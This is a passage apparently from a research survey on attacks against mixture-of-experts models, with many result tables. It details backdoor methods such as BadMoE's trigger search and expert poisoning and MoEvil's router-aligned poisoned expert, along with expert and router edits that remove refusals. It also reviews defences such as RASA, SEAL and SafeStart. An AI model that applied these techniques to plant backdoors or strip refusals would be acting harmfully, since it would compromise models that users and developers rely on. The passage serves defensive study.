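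Router size may affect how easy a router is to attack, since a single layer offers an attacker less to exploit than a small network that processes a video clip. But none of these studies varied router size while holding everything else fixed. Pavlitska and colleagues compared two router designs, one that averages each channel before scoring and one that first applies a convolution, and found that the choice mattered less than the position and number of sparse layers.

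When each expert was a complete network, the number of experts had a small effect. Going from three to five raised RT-ER's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 70.0%. Large numbers of experts hurt performance in the networks of Chen and colleagues, which route in many layers, and in the single-layer tests, because the routers had more paths to learn or each expert received too few images.

### Making a wrong choice less costly

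Several newer designs are meant to limit the damage when routing fails. *Divided We Fall* (2025) uses soft gating, in which several experts contribute to each prediction. This removes the hard routing boundary and lets gradients reach the router during adversarial training, but it takes more computation than sparse routing.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026), by contrast, relies more on the router. Its experts resist different kinds of perturbation, such as many tiny changes or a few large ones, and the router sends each input to the expert that suits it. This way, no single set of weights has to resist every kind. But the design would also give an attacker a strong reason to target the router, since a misdirected input could reach an expert trained for a different kind of attack.

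For language models, the closest work concerns reliability. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, note that a balanced router may still send tokens to experts with too little training on them. Like RT-ER, their method strengthens experts that the router did not rank first. It does this by giving high-loss routing outcomes more weight in training. The method raised the average score of a 10.3-billion-parameter model on seven tasks from 0.663 to 0.677. The tests included no attacker, so any gain in robustness against deliberate misrouting is unknown.

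## Can a backdoor be hidden in an expert and reached through the router?

An attacker who alters a model before others install it can hide a backdoor in a few of its experts. In the most thorough tests, an attack called BadMoE produced the planted response more than 98% of the time on most tasks in three language models, and barely changed performance on ordinary inputs. There is some doubt about how much the router contributes, because a plain fixed trigger often worked just as well in the same tests.

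### Why a rarely used expert is a good hiding place

In the usual setting, an attacker fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker has white-box access while preparing the copy but does not control the servers that later run it, so the trigger has to work through the model's ordinary router.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, hid the backdoor in experts that a chosen task rarely uses. Routers often distribute a task's tokens very unevenly, so some experts process only a few. Changing one of these experts should have little effect on ordinary answers, and a user who tests the altered model on ordinary inputs seldom runs the changed weights. Later training on clean data also seldom corrects them, because an expert learns only from the tokens it processes.

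### The three stages of BadMoE

The attacker works on the experts of a single layer and leaves the router unchanged throughout.

1. Find under-used experts. The attacker runs 200 ordinary examples of the task through the model and counts the share of tokens that each expert processes. The two experts with the lowest shares become the targets.
2. Find a trigger. With all weights fixed, a gradient-guided search looks for a two-token phrase that the existing router sends to both target experts. Among the phrases that pass this test, it favours one about as predictable as the task's normal text. If no phrase passes, the attacker moves one place up the ranking of least-used experts and searches again.
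3. Adapt the experts. The attacker inserts the trigger into 1% of the training examples, replaces their answers with the planted response, and fine-tunes the model on the whole set.

The attack fails without the two target experts, but the backdoor is not confined to them because the third stage also changes the attention modules.

### How routing mass limits the damage

Suppose fine-tuning changes the output of expert i for a token z by Δ_i(z). If the token's representation and its routing stay the same, the layer's output changes by the sum of g_i(z) · Δ_i(z) over the altered experts that the router selected. Let Γ be the largest length that any of these changes can have. Wang and colleagues then use the triangle inequality to show that

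‖Δh(z)‖ ≤ Γ · m(z),

where Δh(z) is the change in the layer's output and m(z) is the routing mass on the altered experts. The table works this out for Γ = 10 and the gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27 from the earlier four-expert example.

| Experts that process the token | Routing mass on altered experts | Largest possible change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Two unaltered experts | 0 | 0 |
| An altered expert as second choice | 0.27 | 2.7 |
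| An altered expert as first choice | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| Two altered experts | 1 | 10 |

The real change can be smaller. If the two experts in the last row each change by 10 in opposite directions, the layer's output changes by only 4.6.

The bound explains why the attacker wants a trigger that raises the routing mass, since an altered expert has no direct effect on a token that isn't routed to it. A high routing mass allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee the planted response. The bound also covers only a single layer and leaves out the altered attention modules, which can change z.

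### Success rates and clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B on five tasks, using two datasets for the first. The planted response was a fixed label in the three classification tasks, and an insult at the start of the answer or a refusal to answer in the other two. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
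|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| News topic | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Emotion in tweets | 61.6% | 76.3% | 92.6% |
| Adding an insult | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Refusing to answer | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Fourteen of the 18 results are above 98%. The weakest were on emotion in tweets, where results on Mixtral and OLMoE also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 18 to 20 points. For the last two tasks, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained certain words. These tests therefore measure control over one preset response, which is much easier than making a model argue for whatever the attacker wants.

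For comparison, the team fine-tuned each model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean classification inputs was at most 0.7 percentage points lower than that of these clean models. A language model also rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, and the largest drop was 0.07 points. Among 2,464 inputs without a trigger, including code, long documents and 15 languages, the planted insult appeared once.

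### How much does the routing matter?

Wang and colleagues tested cause and effect on the insult task with 200 prompts per model.

| Test | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present, model unchanged | 196 | 198 | 199 |
| Trigger present, altered experts given their original weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger present, altered experts switched off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger present, other experts switched off instead | 197 | 198 | 199 |
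| No trigger, some tokens forced into the altered experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The altered experts are necessary for the backdoor, since restoring or silencing them removed the insult completely. Routing alone isn't enough, because ordinary tokens that reach these experts don't set off the backdoor (last row). The experts appear to have learned to respond to the trigger itself.

On Mixtral, the altered experts processed 19.6% and 22.4% of the tokens in clean prompts, close to the 25% that perfectly even routing would give. The argument for hiding a backdoor in a rarely used expert fits the other two models much better. OLMoE's altered experts processed 1.9% and 0.3% of tokens, against an even share of 12.5%, and DeepSeek-MoE's processed about 3% each, against an even share of 9.4%. The attack still worked about as well on Mixtral as on the other two models.

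The researchers also found that at least one trigger token reached an altered expert in every triggered test input. For Mixtral, this is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with eight experts, at least one of two randomly routed tokens would reach an altered expert 71% of the time.

A further experiment compared the searched trigger with a fixed phrase, and compared changing the two chosen experts with changing all of them. It also measured attack success after applying ONION, a filter that uses a small language model to find and delete words that make a prompt look unnatural. The success rates given for ONION are the rates without the filter minus the reported drops.

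| Trigger | Experts changed | Mixtral, no filter | Mixtral, ONION | OLMoE, no filter | OLMoE, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | All | 98.0% | 37.7% | 100.0% | 40.0% |
| Fixed phrase | Two | 96.2% | 34.7% | 94.8% | 38.3% |
| Searched | All | 96.3% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 82.5% |
| Searched | Two | 97.8% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 81.0% |

Without the ONION filter, a fixed phrase worked nearly as well as the searched trigger or better, and the number of experts the attacker changed made little difference. The searched trigger's main advantage was against ONION. That advantage may have little to do with routing, because the search also favours natural-looking phrases, which the researchers credit for the result. Running ONION on triggers chosen only for their routing would separate the effect of routing from that of natural wording.

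Choosing rarely used experts also matters less than the attack's design suggests. On the insult task in Mixtral, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time with the least-used experts, 96.2% with experts of average use and 84.5% with the most-used. In OLMoE the figures were 99.5%, 74.7% and 94.7%, so success did not fall steadily as usage rose. The quality of ordinary answers was almost the same whichever experts the attacker picked.

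In another test on OLMoE, the researchers altered two experts that the target task rarely used but that a summarisation task used more than any others. Summaries did not get worse, and the backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 prompts. An altered expert can therefore be used often without revealing the backdoor, as long as it has learned to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

### Three related attacks

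Three other attacks plant harmful behaviour using different kinds of access. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, which confines triggered inputs to chosen experts. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) poisons the training images of vision models. *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na and colleagues) describes an attack of the same name, which poisons one language model that a developer later combines with others.

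| Attack | What the attacker controls | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | The weights of a republished model | A preset response after a trigger | Above 98% success in 14 of 18 cases |
| BadSwitch | Weights and training data, and by BadMoE's account also the routing in service | A preset response after a trigger | 53% to 100% success on three models |
| BadPatches | A small share of the training images and their labels | One chosen class for any image with the trigger | 85% to 97% success on four models with 0.05% of images poisoned |
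| MoEvil | One of the language models that become experts | Answers to harmful requests, with no trigger | Harmful answers rose from 0.6% to 79.4% (Llama) and from 2.5% to 64.0% (Qwen) |

#### BadSwitch

Zhao and colleagues put a trigger in half of the training examples and measured how much each expert's gradients differed between triggered and clean inputs. In each layer, they selected the experts with the largest differences, three times as many as a token normally uses. They then retrained the model, allowing triggered inputs to use only those experts.

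An ordinary router does not detect whether an input contains a trigger, so something else has to enforce this restriction. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded that BadSwitch requires control over routing during inference. Without that control, their own adaptation of the attack succeeded at most 15.7% of the time. On DeepSeek-MoE with SST-2, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported 100%.

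The attack may not need to restrict triggered inputs to a few experts, though. When Zhao and colleagues let those inputs use all eight experts of a Switch Transformer, which is ordinary routing, the attack still succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% when the inputs were limited to three. The low figures in the adaptation may come from training with the restriction and testing without it. The 3.4-point gap is hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues' tables give success rates of 69.9%, 78.4% and 90.4% for what appear to be the same settings.

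If BadSwitch needs control of the routing while the model is being served, it is much less worrying, because someone who controls the serving software could change the answers directly.

#### BadPatches

Some vision models save computation by discarding image patches that the router scores low, which are often background. A trigger in the corner of an image might therefore never reach an expert. Te Lintelo and colleagues used a simple image-processing method that requires no access to the model to find the patches most likely to show the foreground, then put a tiny black square in each of the top 16. Together the squares changed as many pixels as one larger square in the corner. Unlike BadMoE, this approach sends the trigger to busy experts.

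With 0.05% of the training images poisoned, the trigger made of 16 small squares succeeded 84.5% of the time on V-MoE, and the corner square succeeded 1.6% of the time. At the poisoning rate that worked best for each trigger, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7 to 3.1 points. The abstract's figure of 83.2% with only 0.01% poisoned comes from one combination of model and trigger, in which the trigger covered every patch. Every other combination at that rate succeeded 35% of the time or less.

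Routing probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. One of the four models, ViMoE, discards no patches, yet the small squares succeeded 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the corner square. The researchers also suggest that a trigger can lose its effect when patch boundaries cut through it, but the 12-pixel corner square fits inside one of ViMoE's 14-pixel patches. Sixteen squares near the main object may be easier to learn than one in the corner. Testing the same 16 squares in background patches would help settle this.

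#### MoEvil

Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model with little compute by using the feed-forward blocks of several fine-tuned language models as experts. They then train a new router on examples of each model's speciality. In MoEvil, the attacker publishes one of these fine-tuned models and never sees the router.

Kim and colleagues started with a model specialised in mathematics and trained it to prefer harmful answers to safe ones. They also adjusted it so that its internal representations of the first few tokens of a harmful answer resembled those of its mathematical answers. A router that has learned to send mathematics to this model tends to send it the opening of a harmful answer too. The opening matters most because a model that has begun to comply with a harmful request usually continues.

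The tests combined four models of about three billion parameters each, with k = 2, and used 520 harmful requests. A separate model judged 79.4% of the Llama mixture's answers to be harmful. Two simpler ways of poisoning the same expert, without the adjustment aimed at the router, gave 0.8% and 51.9%. Of the four attacks, this one provides the clearest evidence that influencing the router makes a difference.

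The rate of harmful answers depends on how the developer builds the mixture. It fell to 54.6% with six experts instead of four, and to 32.9% when the router sampled only one expert per token. The poisoned mixture performed about as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only those would see nothing wrong.

### Defences designed for ordinary models

Wang and colleagues tried seven general defences and report success rates for six, all from a single training run of Mixtral on the insult task. The table also shows a backdoor triggered by a fixed, unusual phrase.

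| Defence | BadMoE | Fixed unusual phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| ONION filter | 96.0% | 36.5% |
| Further fine-tuning on clean data | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Removing some weights (pruning) | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| Storing weights in fewer bits | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| CROW, a method for repairing a model's weights | 81.5% | 34.0% |

BadMoE's attack success rate stayed above 80% against all six defences, but four of them also did little against the fixed phrase. The seventh defence, BAIT, scans models for backdoors and flags any that score 0.9 or more. It missed the backdoored Mixtral and OLMoE models, which scored between 0.75 and 0.83. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because clean models sometimes scored higher than backdoored ones.

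Longer fine-tuning, with three passes through 4,000 clean examples, left the success rate at 92.5%. The researchers did not test full retraining of all the weights, training on human preferences, or merging with another model.

### Removing or bypassing quiet experts

Two defences specific to mixtures of experts worked much better but had drawbacks. Neither requires the operator to know the trigger or which experts the attacker altered. The first removes under-used experts from every layer. The second keeps all the weights but blocks the least-used experts in each layer (two of eight in Mixtral and eight of 64 in OLMoE) and sends their tokens to the next-best expert. The table includes two tasks unrelated to the backdoor.

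| Model | Defence | Attack success | Answer quality (1–10) | Summarisation score | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral | Remove | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral | Bypass | 18.0% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE | None | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE | Remove | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE | Bypass | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

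The damage from removal is not very surprising, because the researchers removed every expert with below-average use. Their threshold was 25% of tokens in Mixtral and 12.5% in OLMoE, the share each expert would process if tokens were spread evenly. A lower threshold would harm the model less but might leave the altered experts in place, especially in Mixtral, where their use was close to average.

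Bypassing is the better compromise, particularly for models with many experts. However, an attacker who expected it could pick experts that are used more often. In Mixtral, BadMoE succeeded 96.2% of the time with experts of average usage, and blocking the least-used ones would probably miss those. Nobody appears to have tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Looking for traces of tampering

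How often each expert is used reveals little about the backdoor. Even when Wang and colleagues put the trigger in all 800 test inputs, the altered experts were used less than the typical expert. The trigger is only two tokens long, so it hardly changes total usage. Grouping inputs by the model's internal values identified triggered inputs when they made up at least 10% of the traffic, but not when they made up 1% to 5%.

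An auditor who has a trusted copy of the original model can also compare it with the suspect model. On Mixtral with the news-topic task, this comparison correctly identified both altered experts. The size of the change didn't show whether it was malicious, because harmless fine-tuning under matched conditions changed the weights by about the same amount.

The best signal, the size of the experts' outputs, detected 55% of the backdoored model's test prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless model's. Two signals based on routing did no better than chance, as one would expect when the attacker leaves the router unchanged. They might be more useful against the malicious router described earlier, which overloads one processor.

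An auditor may be somewhat better off than this comparison suggests. Someone fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes has little reason to change exactly two experts in one layer, so that pattern could itself be suspicious. In the tests above, restoring the two experts' original weights from a trusted copy also removed the backdoor completely. Users without a trusted copy have to rely on knowing where their model came from.

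### Repairing a poisoned dataset or a combined model

Backdoors planted through training data need different repairs. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested a standard method that removes neurons inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the model. On V-MoE, removing 10% to 30% of the neurons in the experts barely changed the attack's success rate, which started at 93.3%. Retraining for five passes through clean data then lowered it to between 31.4% and 35.2%. The same treatment reduced the corner-square attack's success rate from 63.6% to about 4%.

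They think removing inactive neurons failed because the trigger passes through the same busy experts that recognise ordinary objects. They suggest watching for an expert that becomes unusually busy only when the model predicts one particular class, but did not test this.

Kim and colleagues defended against MoEvil with the attack's own method, training a second expert to attract harmful requests and refuse them. This reduced the share of harmful answers from 79.4% to 29.8%. The test favoured the defender, who knew how the attack worked and trained on the same harmful requests as the attacker.

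Training the finished mixture to refuse harmful requests worked better when only one expert was poisoned, even if the developer updated only the router. With two or more poisoned experts, updating only the router was largely ineffective, because the harmful behaviour stayed in the experts and the router had fewer safe ones to choose from. Updating the experts in four of the layers as well substantially reduced harmful answers, even with two or three poisoned experts. This required training 3,512 times as many parameters, largely because the routers are so small.

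## Does a language model's refusal of harmful requests depend on a few experts?

In some models, changes to a few experts or routers remove many refusals, but this doesn't show that refusal is stored in those experts. Routing seems to follow a request's topic much more closely than whether the model refuses it. Some refusal behaviour lies outside the experts. Two defences, one that retrains selected experts and one that retrains shared experts, reduced harmful answers considerably, but each had a drawback or a case where it backfired.

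### Two explanations of refusal

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, and in a mixture-of-experts model this training could take effect in the router or in the experts. Under the routing explanation, the router sends a harmful request to particular experts that produce the refusal, and the request would get an answer if it went to other experts. Under the expert explanation, the router sends a chemistry question to chemistry experts whether or not it is harmful, and those experts have learned to refuse the harmful ones.

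| Experiment | If routing decides | If the topic's experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare harmful and harmless requests on one topic | Different experts run | Mostly the same experts run |
| Compare a refusal and an answer to one request | Different experts run | Mostly the same experts run |
| Change the routing, keep the experts' weights | Refusals stop and answers stay competent | Answers become less competent |
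| Keep the routing, retrain the experts | Refusals can stop | Refusals can stop |
| Disable experts that harmful requests use often | Refusals can stop | Refusals can stop |

Retraining or disabling experts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both are consistent with the same result. It is more informative to compare the router's choices directly, or to change the routing and check whether the answers still make sense.

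### Why frequent use doesn't prove importance

Studies usually score an expert by how much more often the router picks it for harmful requests than for harmless ones. An expert that processes 30% of the tokens in harmful requests and 10% in harmless ones would score 0.20. Other studies alter one expert or one layer's router and measure how much refusal changes.

A high frequency score can reflect the topic of the requests. If the harmful requests are mostly about chemicals and the harmless ones about travel, chemistry experts will score highly even if they have nothing to do with refusal. An expert might also respond to harmful content without producing the refusal, which could come from another expert that runs equally often on both sets.

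Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested whether an expert's frequency score predicts its effect on refusal. They confined a known intervention, which suppresses refusal by changing a layer's internal values, to one expert and measured how much of its effect remained. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE with three system prompt settings each. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between an expert's frequency score and its measured effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Experts with high frequency scores had a significantly larger effect than randomly chosen ones only in gpt-oss-20b. In Mixtral with a short safety instruction, the random experts had the larger effect.

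The frequency score in this test counted only the top-ranked expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, that expert has about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth-ranked expert, so the score left out three experts that contribute almost as much.

Marbut and colleagues also found that refusal doesn't depend entirely on the experts. On average, a single expert recovered 78% of the whole-layer effect when the researchers could choose it from many layers, but only 54% at the layer and token position where the original intervention worked best. All the selected experts together recovered 61% there. The rest of the signal bypasses the experts, through the attention step or the residual connection. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced the share recovered at that location from 76% to less than half. They suggest that attention carries refusals based on such instructions, but they did not isolate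 attention to test this.

### Does routing follow the topic or the refusal?

*RASET*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), compares router choices most directly. In one test, they ran the same harmful request with a refusal and then with a compliant answer, and compared the routing of the two texts. They used a comparison between refusals of different requests as the baseline. In another test, they took harmless coding and translation tasks and added an instruction to refuse, with a change of task as the baseline. They also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure.

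The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of routing weights are identical, and the number of experts in both top-eight lists.

| What changed | Divergence | Baseline divergence | Shared experts | Baseline shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer, gpt-oss-20b | 0.043 | 0.247 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Refusal or answer, Qwen3-30B | 0.014 | 0.349 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
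| Refusal or answer, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.005 | 0.031 | 7.84 | 5.79 |
| Instruction to refuse, coding | 0.010 | 0.338 | 7.04 | 2.93 |
| Instruction to refuse, translation | 0.035 | 0.338 | 7.68 | 2.93 |
| Harmful or harmless intent | 0.101 | 0.228–0.236 | n/a | n/a |

The first five rows favour the expert explanation. The last row is weaker evidence, because changing a request's intent produced a routing difference more than 40% as large as the difference between unrelated requests. Imperfect matching may account for some of this. Zhang and colleagues list only seven pairs, and several differ in topic as well as intent (one replaces deceiving a boss with getting a good job).

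They then retrained a few experts in each of five models with the router frozen, and the models gave high-quality harmful answers to 50.5% of requests on average. This result fits the expert explanation, but retraining dedicated refusal experts should also remove refusals, so on its own it fits the routing explanation too, and the routing comparisons are better evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also found that methods that steer the router while the model runs were much less successful when only coherent, on-topic answers counted. The expert explanation predicts this result, although the researchers ran those competing methods themselves.

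### What counts as a bypassed safeguard

Other studies report large effects from changing experts, routers or inputs. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its refusal rate by 22%. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing five routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the attack success rate to 79%, more than four times the original rate. *RouteHijack* (Xu and colleagues, May 2026) reports that altered inputs raised the average success rate from 7.1% to 69.3%. *MisRouter* (Fei and colleagues, May 2026) reports a success rate of 39.7% on hosted services, compared with 20.8% for earlier methods.

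The percentages for these attacks aren't directly comparable, because the models, baselines and rules for success differ. The choice of judge alone can change the percentage a lot. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 150 responses to several automated judges and to three of the paper's authors.

| Judge | Responses counted as successful attacks | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 59.3% | 100% |
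| JailbreakBench's classifier | 72.7% | 82.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, harmfulness score of 10 out of 10 | 67.3% | 90.7% |
| Harmful, readable and of high quality | 63.3% | 94.7% |

The judges mostly erred by counting garbled or useless text as success. In another study, Marbut and colleagues found 85% agreement between their judge and six human raters, so that judge may also make mistakes.

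Studies that edit the model are better evidence of where refusal is located than of new risks, because anyone who can edit a model can remove its safeguards in other ways. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, four models without any added defence gave harmful answers to between 53% and 94% of requests. The fine-tuning didn't require finding any safety-relevant experts.

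Attacks that need only inputs are more relevant to a hosted service. But a successful attack doesn't prove that routing caused the failure, because any change in wording changes the token representations and therefore usually some of the routing. A good test would restore the original routing for the altered input and check whether the refusal returned.

### Repairing experts without a routing shortcut

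In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used routing restoration to study safety training. They suspected that retraining all of a model's weights could make it look safer by routing requests away from unsafe experts without correcting those experts. They call this an alignment shortcut.

Their method, RASA, uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful purpose. The model refuses the plain version but answers a jailbreak version, one disguised to get past the refusal. Each expert i gets the score

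Δ_i = P(i runs | jailbreak version) − P(i runs | plain version),

and those with the highest scores count as safety-critical. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Freeze the router and train the selected experts to refuse the jailbreak versions.
2. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreak versions like the plain ones.

The router's loss in the second step is

(1/L) Σ KL(p_plain ‖ p_jailbreak), summed over the L layers,

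where each p is the average set of routing weights for that version of the prompts. Formally, the expert training is nested inside the router training, the reverse of AdvMoE, the alternating method for image classifiers.

The main tests used three published jailbreak methods on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and RASA's training used all three. The table shows the range of harmless responses across the methods. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions that the model declined to answer, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

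| Model | Version | Harmless responses | MMLU | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Original | 10–47% | 38% | 17% |
| OLMoE | Steering experts while the model runs | 13–50% | 38% | 17% |
| OLMoE | Fine-tuning with routing kept close to a safe model | 18–53% | 34% | 22% |
| OLMoE | RASA | 98–100% | 42% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B | Original | 4–9% | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B | Steering experts while the model runs | 7–11% | 74% | 6% |
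| Qwen3-30B | Fine-tuning with routing kept close to a safe model | 8–13% | 75% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | RASA | 100% | 81% | 24% |

On Mixtral, at least 97% of responses were harmless after the same training. On a separate set of harmful requests, 87% to 99% of OLMoE's responses were also harmless after RASA, but these requests used the same three jailbreak methods as the training. Training against one method did not always protect against the others. For example, after training against one, Qwen3-30B gave harmless responses to 0% and 6% of requests using the other two. Against automated attackers that adapt over several turns, OLMoE trained with a version of RASA for conversations was harmless only 45% to 55% of the time.

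The method took little compute. On OLMoE, finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, and each of three training rounds took about four minutes on four H100s. On Qwen3-30B, finding the experts took about 1.5 hours and each training round about nine minutes. The bigger drawback is over-refusal, which rose almost fivefold on Qwen3-30B. Fully retraining that model led to much more over-refusal, between 50% and 97%.

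#### Did the training repair a few experts?

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues applied the original model's routing while each retrained OLMoE model processed the prompt. The share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61% for the fully retrained model, and from 100% to 94–96% for the model retrained with RASA. Between half and three quarters of the gain from full retraining therefore depended on changed routing. The rest remained under the original routing, so full retraining also repaired some experts.

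Their further evidence that the selected experts are responsible is less convincing. Restoring those experts' original weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring randomly chosen experts cut them only to 92%. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so restoring them undid most of the training, and many of the random ones had never changed. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%. This shows that the new refusals depend on the retrained experts, but not that the original model's refusals depended on the same experts.

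RASA also retrained more than a few experts. Over the course of training on OLMoE, it selected between 234 and 265 of the model's 1,024 experts, and 86% to 96% of those were in the first four layers. These layers have 256 experts in total, so RASA retrained roughly four fifths or more of the experts in them.

Training randomly chosen experts also blocked the jailbreak method it targeted, and often transferred better to other methods, but over-refusal was 22 to 72 percentage points higher than with RASA. If a study reports only how often responses are harmless, readers can't tell whether its method found the right experts or just made the model refuse more.

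Liang and colleagues tested an attack designed to avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded 12% of the time against RASA and 60% of the time against full retraining. The test covered only one attack on one model.

### Putting refusal in the shared expert

A defender can avoid the routing problem by training the shared expert, which processes every token. SEAL does this with LoRA adapters, small added weight matrices that amount to between 0.06% and 0.25% of the model's parameters. It trains them on 41,251 pairs of responses using direct preference optimization, which makes the model favour the safer response in each pair.

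The table shows the attack success rate without and with SEAL. "Neurons removed" means the attacker disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts and then sent plain harmful requests. Capability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Neurons removed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 39.4% → 14.8% | 49.9 → 49.5 |
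| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 48.0% → 25.5% | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% | 69.6 → 69.2 |

SEAL worked well on plain requests but left much of the risk from jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. It made Qwen3.5-35B more vulnerable when the attacker removed neurons from the routed experts. That model's shared expert has only 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as Qwen1.5-MoE's, and Meng and colleagues think most of its safety behaviour lies in the routed experts. A variant, SEAL++, discourages changes to neurons that already respond to harmful requests. It did better than SEAL in some tests and worse in others, and it didn't fix the problem with Qwen3.5-35B.

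On Qwen1.5-MoE, training the shared expert with SEAL++ lowered attack success on plain requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training three routed experts with a similar number of parameters lowered it only to 22.2%. Training the shared and routed experts together lowered it to 8.2%. A model's refusals therefore don't have to depend on the router, but routed experts still contribute.

In their abstract, Meng and colleagues report that combining their method with router-level defences lowers attack success to 4.8%. But in their experiments, that figure comes from training shared and routed experts together, and they leave tests with router-level defences to future work. None of the five capability benchmarks measures over-refusal, which rose under RASA.

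### When operators run fewer experts

Refusal can also weaken without an attack on the experts. Some operators lower k, the number of experts each token uses, after training to save time. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept about two thirds of the usual experts in nine models. They then sent the models 472 harmful requests with a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

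The share of harmful answers rose significantly in three models, by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The rise in Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points when measured with human labels. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points, so an operator who tested only accuracy would probably miss the change.

None of the three models rescales the gate weights after selection, so using fewer experts also shrinks the experts' combined contribution. The four tested models that do rescale showed no significant rise under this jailbreak. The lack of rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because two other models that don't rescale showed no significant rise either.

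Most of the damage happened while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. Zhang and colleagues averaged routing over the whole response when they compared refusals with answers, so they could have missed a brief difference at the start, where the model settles on refusing or answering.

SafeStart runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the smaller number of experts. On 889 requests that Potraghloo and colleagues held back for a final test, this cut the rise in harmful answers from 5.8–21.4 points to 0.6–2.6 points across the three affected models. It kept at least 85% of the gain in writing speed at batch sizes of 8 and 32.

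## Does learned sensor gating share these weaknesses?

Learned sensor gating shares some of these weaknesses. An attacker who corrupts one sensor can spoil the combined result, partly because the function that weights the sensors also reads the corrupted data. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) altered one of three inputs to a gated car detector that they had trained to resist such attacks. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects without false alarms, fell from 89.4 to between 41.6 and 57.2. Attacks by one user on another have no counterpart in sensor gating, because a vehicle doesn't process strangers' data. Whether sensor gating shares the other weaknesses is mostly untested.

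### One formula for experts and sensors

A self-driving car usually combines a camera, which records colour and shape, with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and often with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in fog and rain. Sensor gating is a learned function that sets how much each sensor's data counts in the combined estimate. Mees, Eitel and Burgard (2017), in *Choosing Smartly*, wrote the combination as

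F(x) = Σ g_i(r(x)) · f_i(x_i), summed over the sensors i = 1, …, M.

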